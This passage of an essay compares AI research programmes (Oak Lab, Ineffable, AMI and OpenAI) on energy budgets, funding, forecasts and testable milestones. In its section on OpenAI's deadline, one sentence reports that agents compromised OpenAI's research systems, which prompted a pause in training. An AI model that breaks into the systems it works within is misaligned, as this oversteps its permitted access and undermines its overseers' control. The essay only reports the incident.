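A rough calculation suggests how hard this is. Suppose each parameter takes one byte, and fetching one bit from memory uses 4 picojoules, roughly what fast memory chips use today. Reading a trillion parameters once then takes 32 joules. On 20 watts, an agent could do this only once every 1.6 seconds, with no energy left for calculating or learning. On 2,000 watts, it could do so about 60 times a second. An agent that used only a small part of its network at each step would need much less energy.

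A 2,000-watt limit is not absurd for today's hardware, and the harder problem is finding an algorithm that learns well within it. Asked in an interview whether this could be done, Javed said that with the right algorithm an agent could be even more efficient than that now. If he is right, part of the claim can be tested long before 2036, because Oak Lab could demonstrate a 2,000-watt version without waiting for better chips. Slow progress in hardware then wouldn't explain a failure to build one.

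### Two companies with a billion dollars each

AMI's seed round (its first major funding) in March 2026 was Europe's largest on record, according to *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* (Patience, 2026). The record lasted until April, when Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, as Kahn reports. Ineffable then had "no product, no revenue, and no public roadmap", according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. It has since hired six senior researchers and managers, whom it calls cofounders, and arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

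The funding is weak evidence about who is right. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion less than a month after announcing that he would leave Meta. Investors later agreed to that figure, paying for his record and his ideas. Some investors are also backing more than one side. Sequoia co-led Ineffable's round and then Oak Lab's, and the venture firm Flying Fish joined both, according to Kahn and to Nichols (2026), in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*. Sutton and Silver disagree about simulated worlds, but an investor can profit from either company without deciding who is right.

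Silver's public record since he founded the company is too short to judge. His strongest recent result, the machine-discovered learning rule Disco57, came from his time at Google DeepMind.

LeCun has made more forecasts, and some are old enough to check. In a podcast in January 2022 he said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model at the centre of AI systems within three to five years. That forecast falls due between 2028 and 2030, and so far language models have become more central. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he still argued in July 2026 that language models would not lead to real intelligence.

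AMI's own timetable is slow. As of mid-November 2026 it had announced no models, products or benchmark results, according to FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts. FutureSearch gives AMI a 15% chance of beating the leading language-model systems on a widely recognised test before 2028, and forecasts AMI's first public release in March 2028. Meanwhile, scientists connected with AMI have published a good deal, including H-JEPA, which learns a hierarchy of world models. LeCun's earlier systems lacked such a hierarchy, but H-JEPA's creators compared it only with single-level JEPAs.

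Competitors are also moving into physical reasoning and robotics, where LeCun's models should eventually do better. FutureSearch notes that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical situations, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes world models and language models as complementary, which is a more modest claim than LeCun's.

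### OpenAI's first deadline

OpenAI is unusual in having set a target date that has already passed. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the intern-level goal.

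Whether the system counts as an intern depends on the definition. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined research tasks under human direction, but doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. Human interns also need help, so the claim is reasonable under OpenAI's loose definition, but it would be false under a stricter one that required independent work.

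The 2028 target is much harder, because a researcher has to choose what to work on. High-level planning still accounts for only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents write. Safety problems could also cause delays. After agents compromised its research systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it says it will slow down or stop again if it can't make a system safe enough.

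In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. That date has arrived. The forecast looks good in mathematics, where AI has solved some of the most famous problems, but models still lack the judgement of a good researcher. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that human-level AI was five to ten years away. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI to start improving itself at an accelerating rate in 2027.

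If the earliest of these dates are right, automated researchers will exist before Oak Lab and AMI finish their work. These researchers could help by running the companies' experiments, but they could also make the companies unnecessary.

### What researchers said about current methods

In March 2025, an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on the future of AI research published the results of the best-known survey on whether current methods are enough. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence.

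Sutton and LeCun could both cite this figure, but it doesn't support either programme in particular. A respondent who doubted scaling might have favoured symbolic reasoning, physical embodiment, or just a few improvements to language models. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed, since reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards were new when the survey appeared and the discoveries in mathematics came more than a year later. A new survey would be more useful if it had separate questions about pretraining, reinforcement learning, continual learning and explicit world models.

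The wording of such surveys can greatly affect the results. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply by 2047, but did not reach 50% for automating every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. A 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests that researchers have no settled view of the date, and that programme leaders' forecasts also deserve some caution.

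### When "worse before better" stops being an excuse

These records are hard to compare, partly because the aims differ. The Alberta Plan's goal is understanding, so clearly showing that a method of finding features can't work would count as progress, though it would be a disaster for a company that had promised a product. Ineffable's goal is so distant that almost any result in its first few years would be compatible with either eventual success or failure.

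The resources differ even more. In October 2025, OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion on computing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. That is over 1,200 times what Ineffable raised. The ratio exaggerates the difference in research resources, because OpenAI's figure covers many years and includes computers that serve its customers. A small laboratory can also buy some of the AI help that OpenAI's researchers use. The median OpenAI researcher uses over $600 worth of AI agents a day. If Oak Lab had 15 people who each used $600 worth on 250 days a year, it would pay about $2.25 million annually.

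Javed warns that results will get worse before they improve, which is another reason for patience. The warning is plausible, but supporters of a failing programme could make the same argument forever, so it needs a time limit.

One way to set a limit is to look at the rate of improvement. Suppose an established method scores 80 on a test and gains 2 points a year, while a new one starts at 20 and gains 15. After two years the new method still trails by 50 to 84, but at these rates it will overtake the established one less than five years from the start. If it gained only 5 points a year, it would need 20 years to catch up. Outsiders can tell these cases apart long before the new method catches up, provided the laboratory publishes results on the same test every year.

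A promising method should also beat the alternatives on some task. Most computer vision researchers ignored neural networks until 2012, but LeCun's networks were already reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s. Oak Lab can use Javed's argument to defend losing to GPT-6 Astra on a general benchmark, but not to defend methods that, after several years, win only on small problems its own founders chose.

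Sutton's hope for Step 2 suggests a deadline of about 2028. By then Oak Lab should be able to show one network that learns many tasks from a single stream of experience, still performs the old ones when they return, and needs no retuning. Outsiders should choose the tasks. This would be a fair test, since Sutton and Javed say they are trying to build such a network. The network needn't outperform a language model, and the plan allows that the first complete prototype may be unimpressive.

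Ineffable has named no milestones, but it has promised that its agent will rediscover human knowledge, and specific rediscoveries could serve as milestones. They would be easy to check because people already know the answers. An agent that had never seen human mathematics might work out how to count, then how to multiply, and then that there are infinitely many primes. For others to judge such results, Ineffable would have to publish what it had built into the simulated world, since finding a rule that the designers put there would be much weaker evidence of the agent's ability.

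A robot that clears a dinner table it has never seen would be a fair test of LeCun's approach, because he uses that task himself to show what current AI lacks. A useful earlier step would be for his planners to reach distant goals without people supplying pictures of the stages in between. If language-model systems learn to clear the table first, AMI might still have a good business in jet engines and factories, but LeCun would have lost his main argument.

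OpenAI should define its 2028 target before the deadline. It could publish a set of research problems now, state how much human help is allowed, and let an outside group such as METR judge the results. Some of the problems should require the system to decide what is worth investigating, because that ability separates a researcher from an intern.
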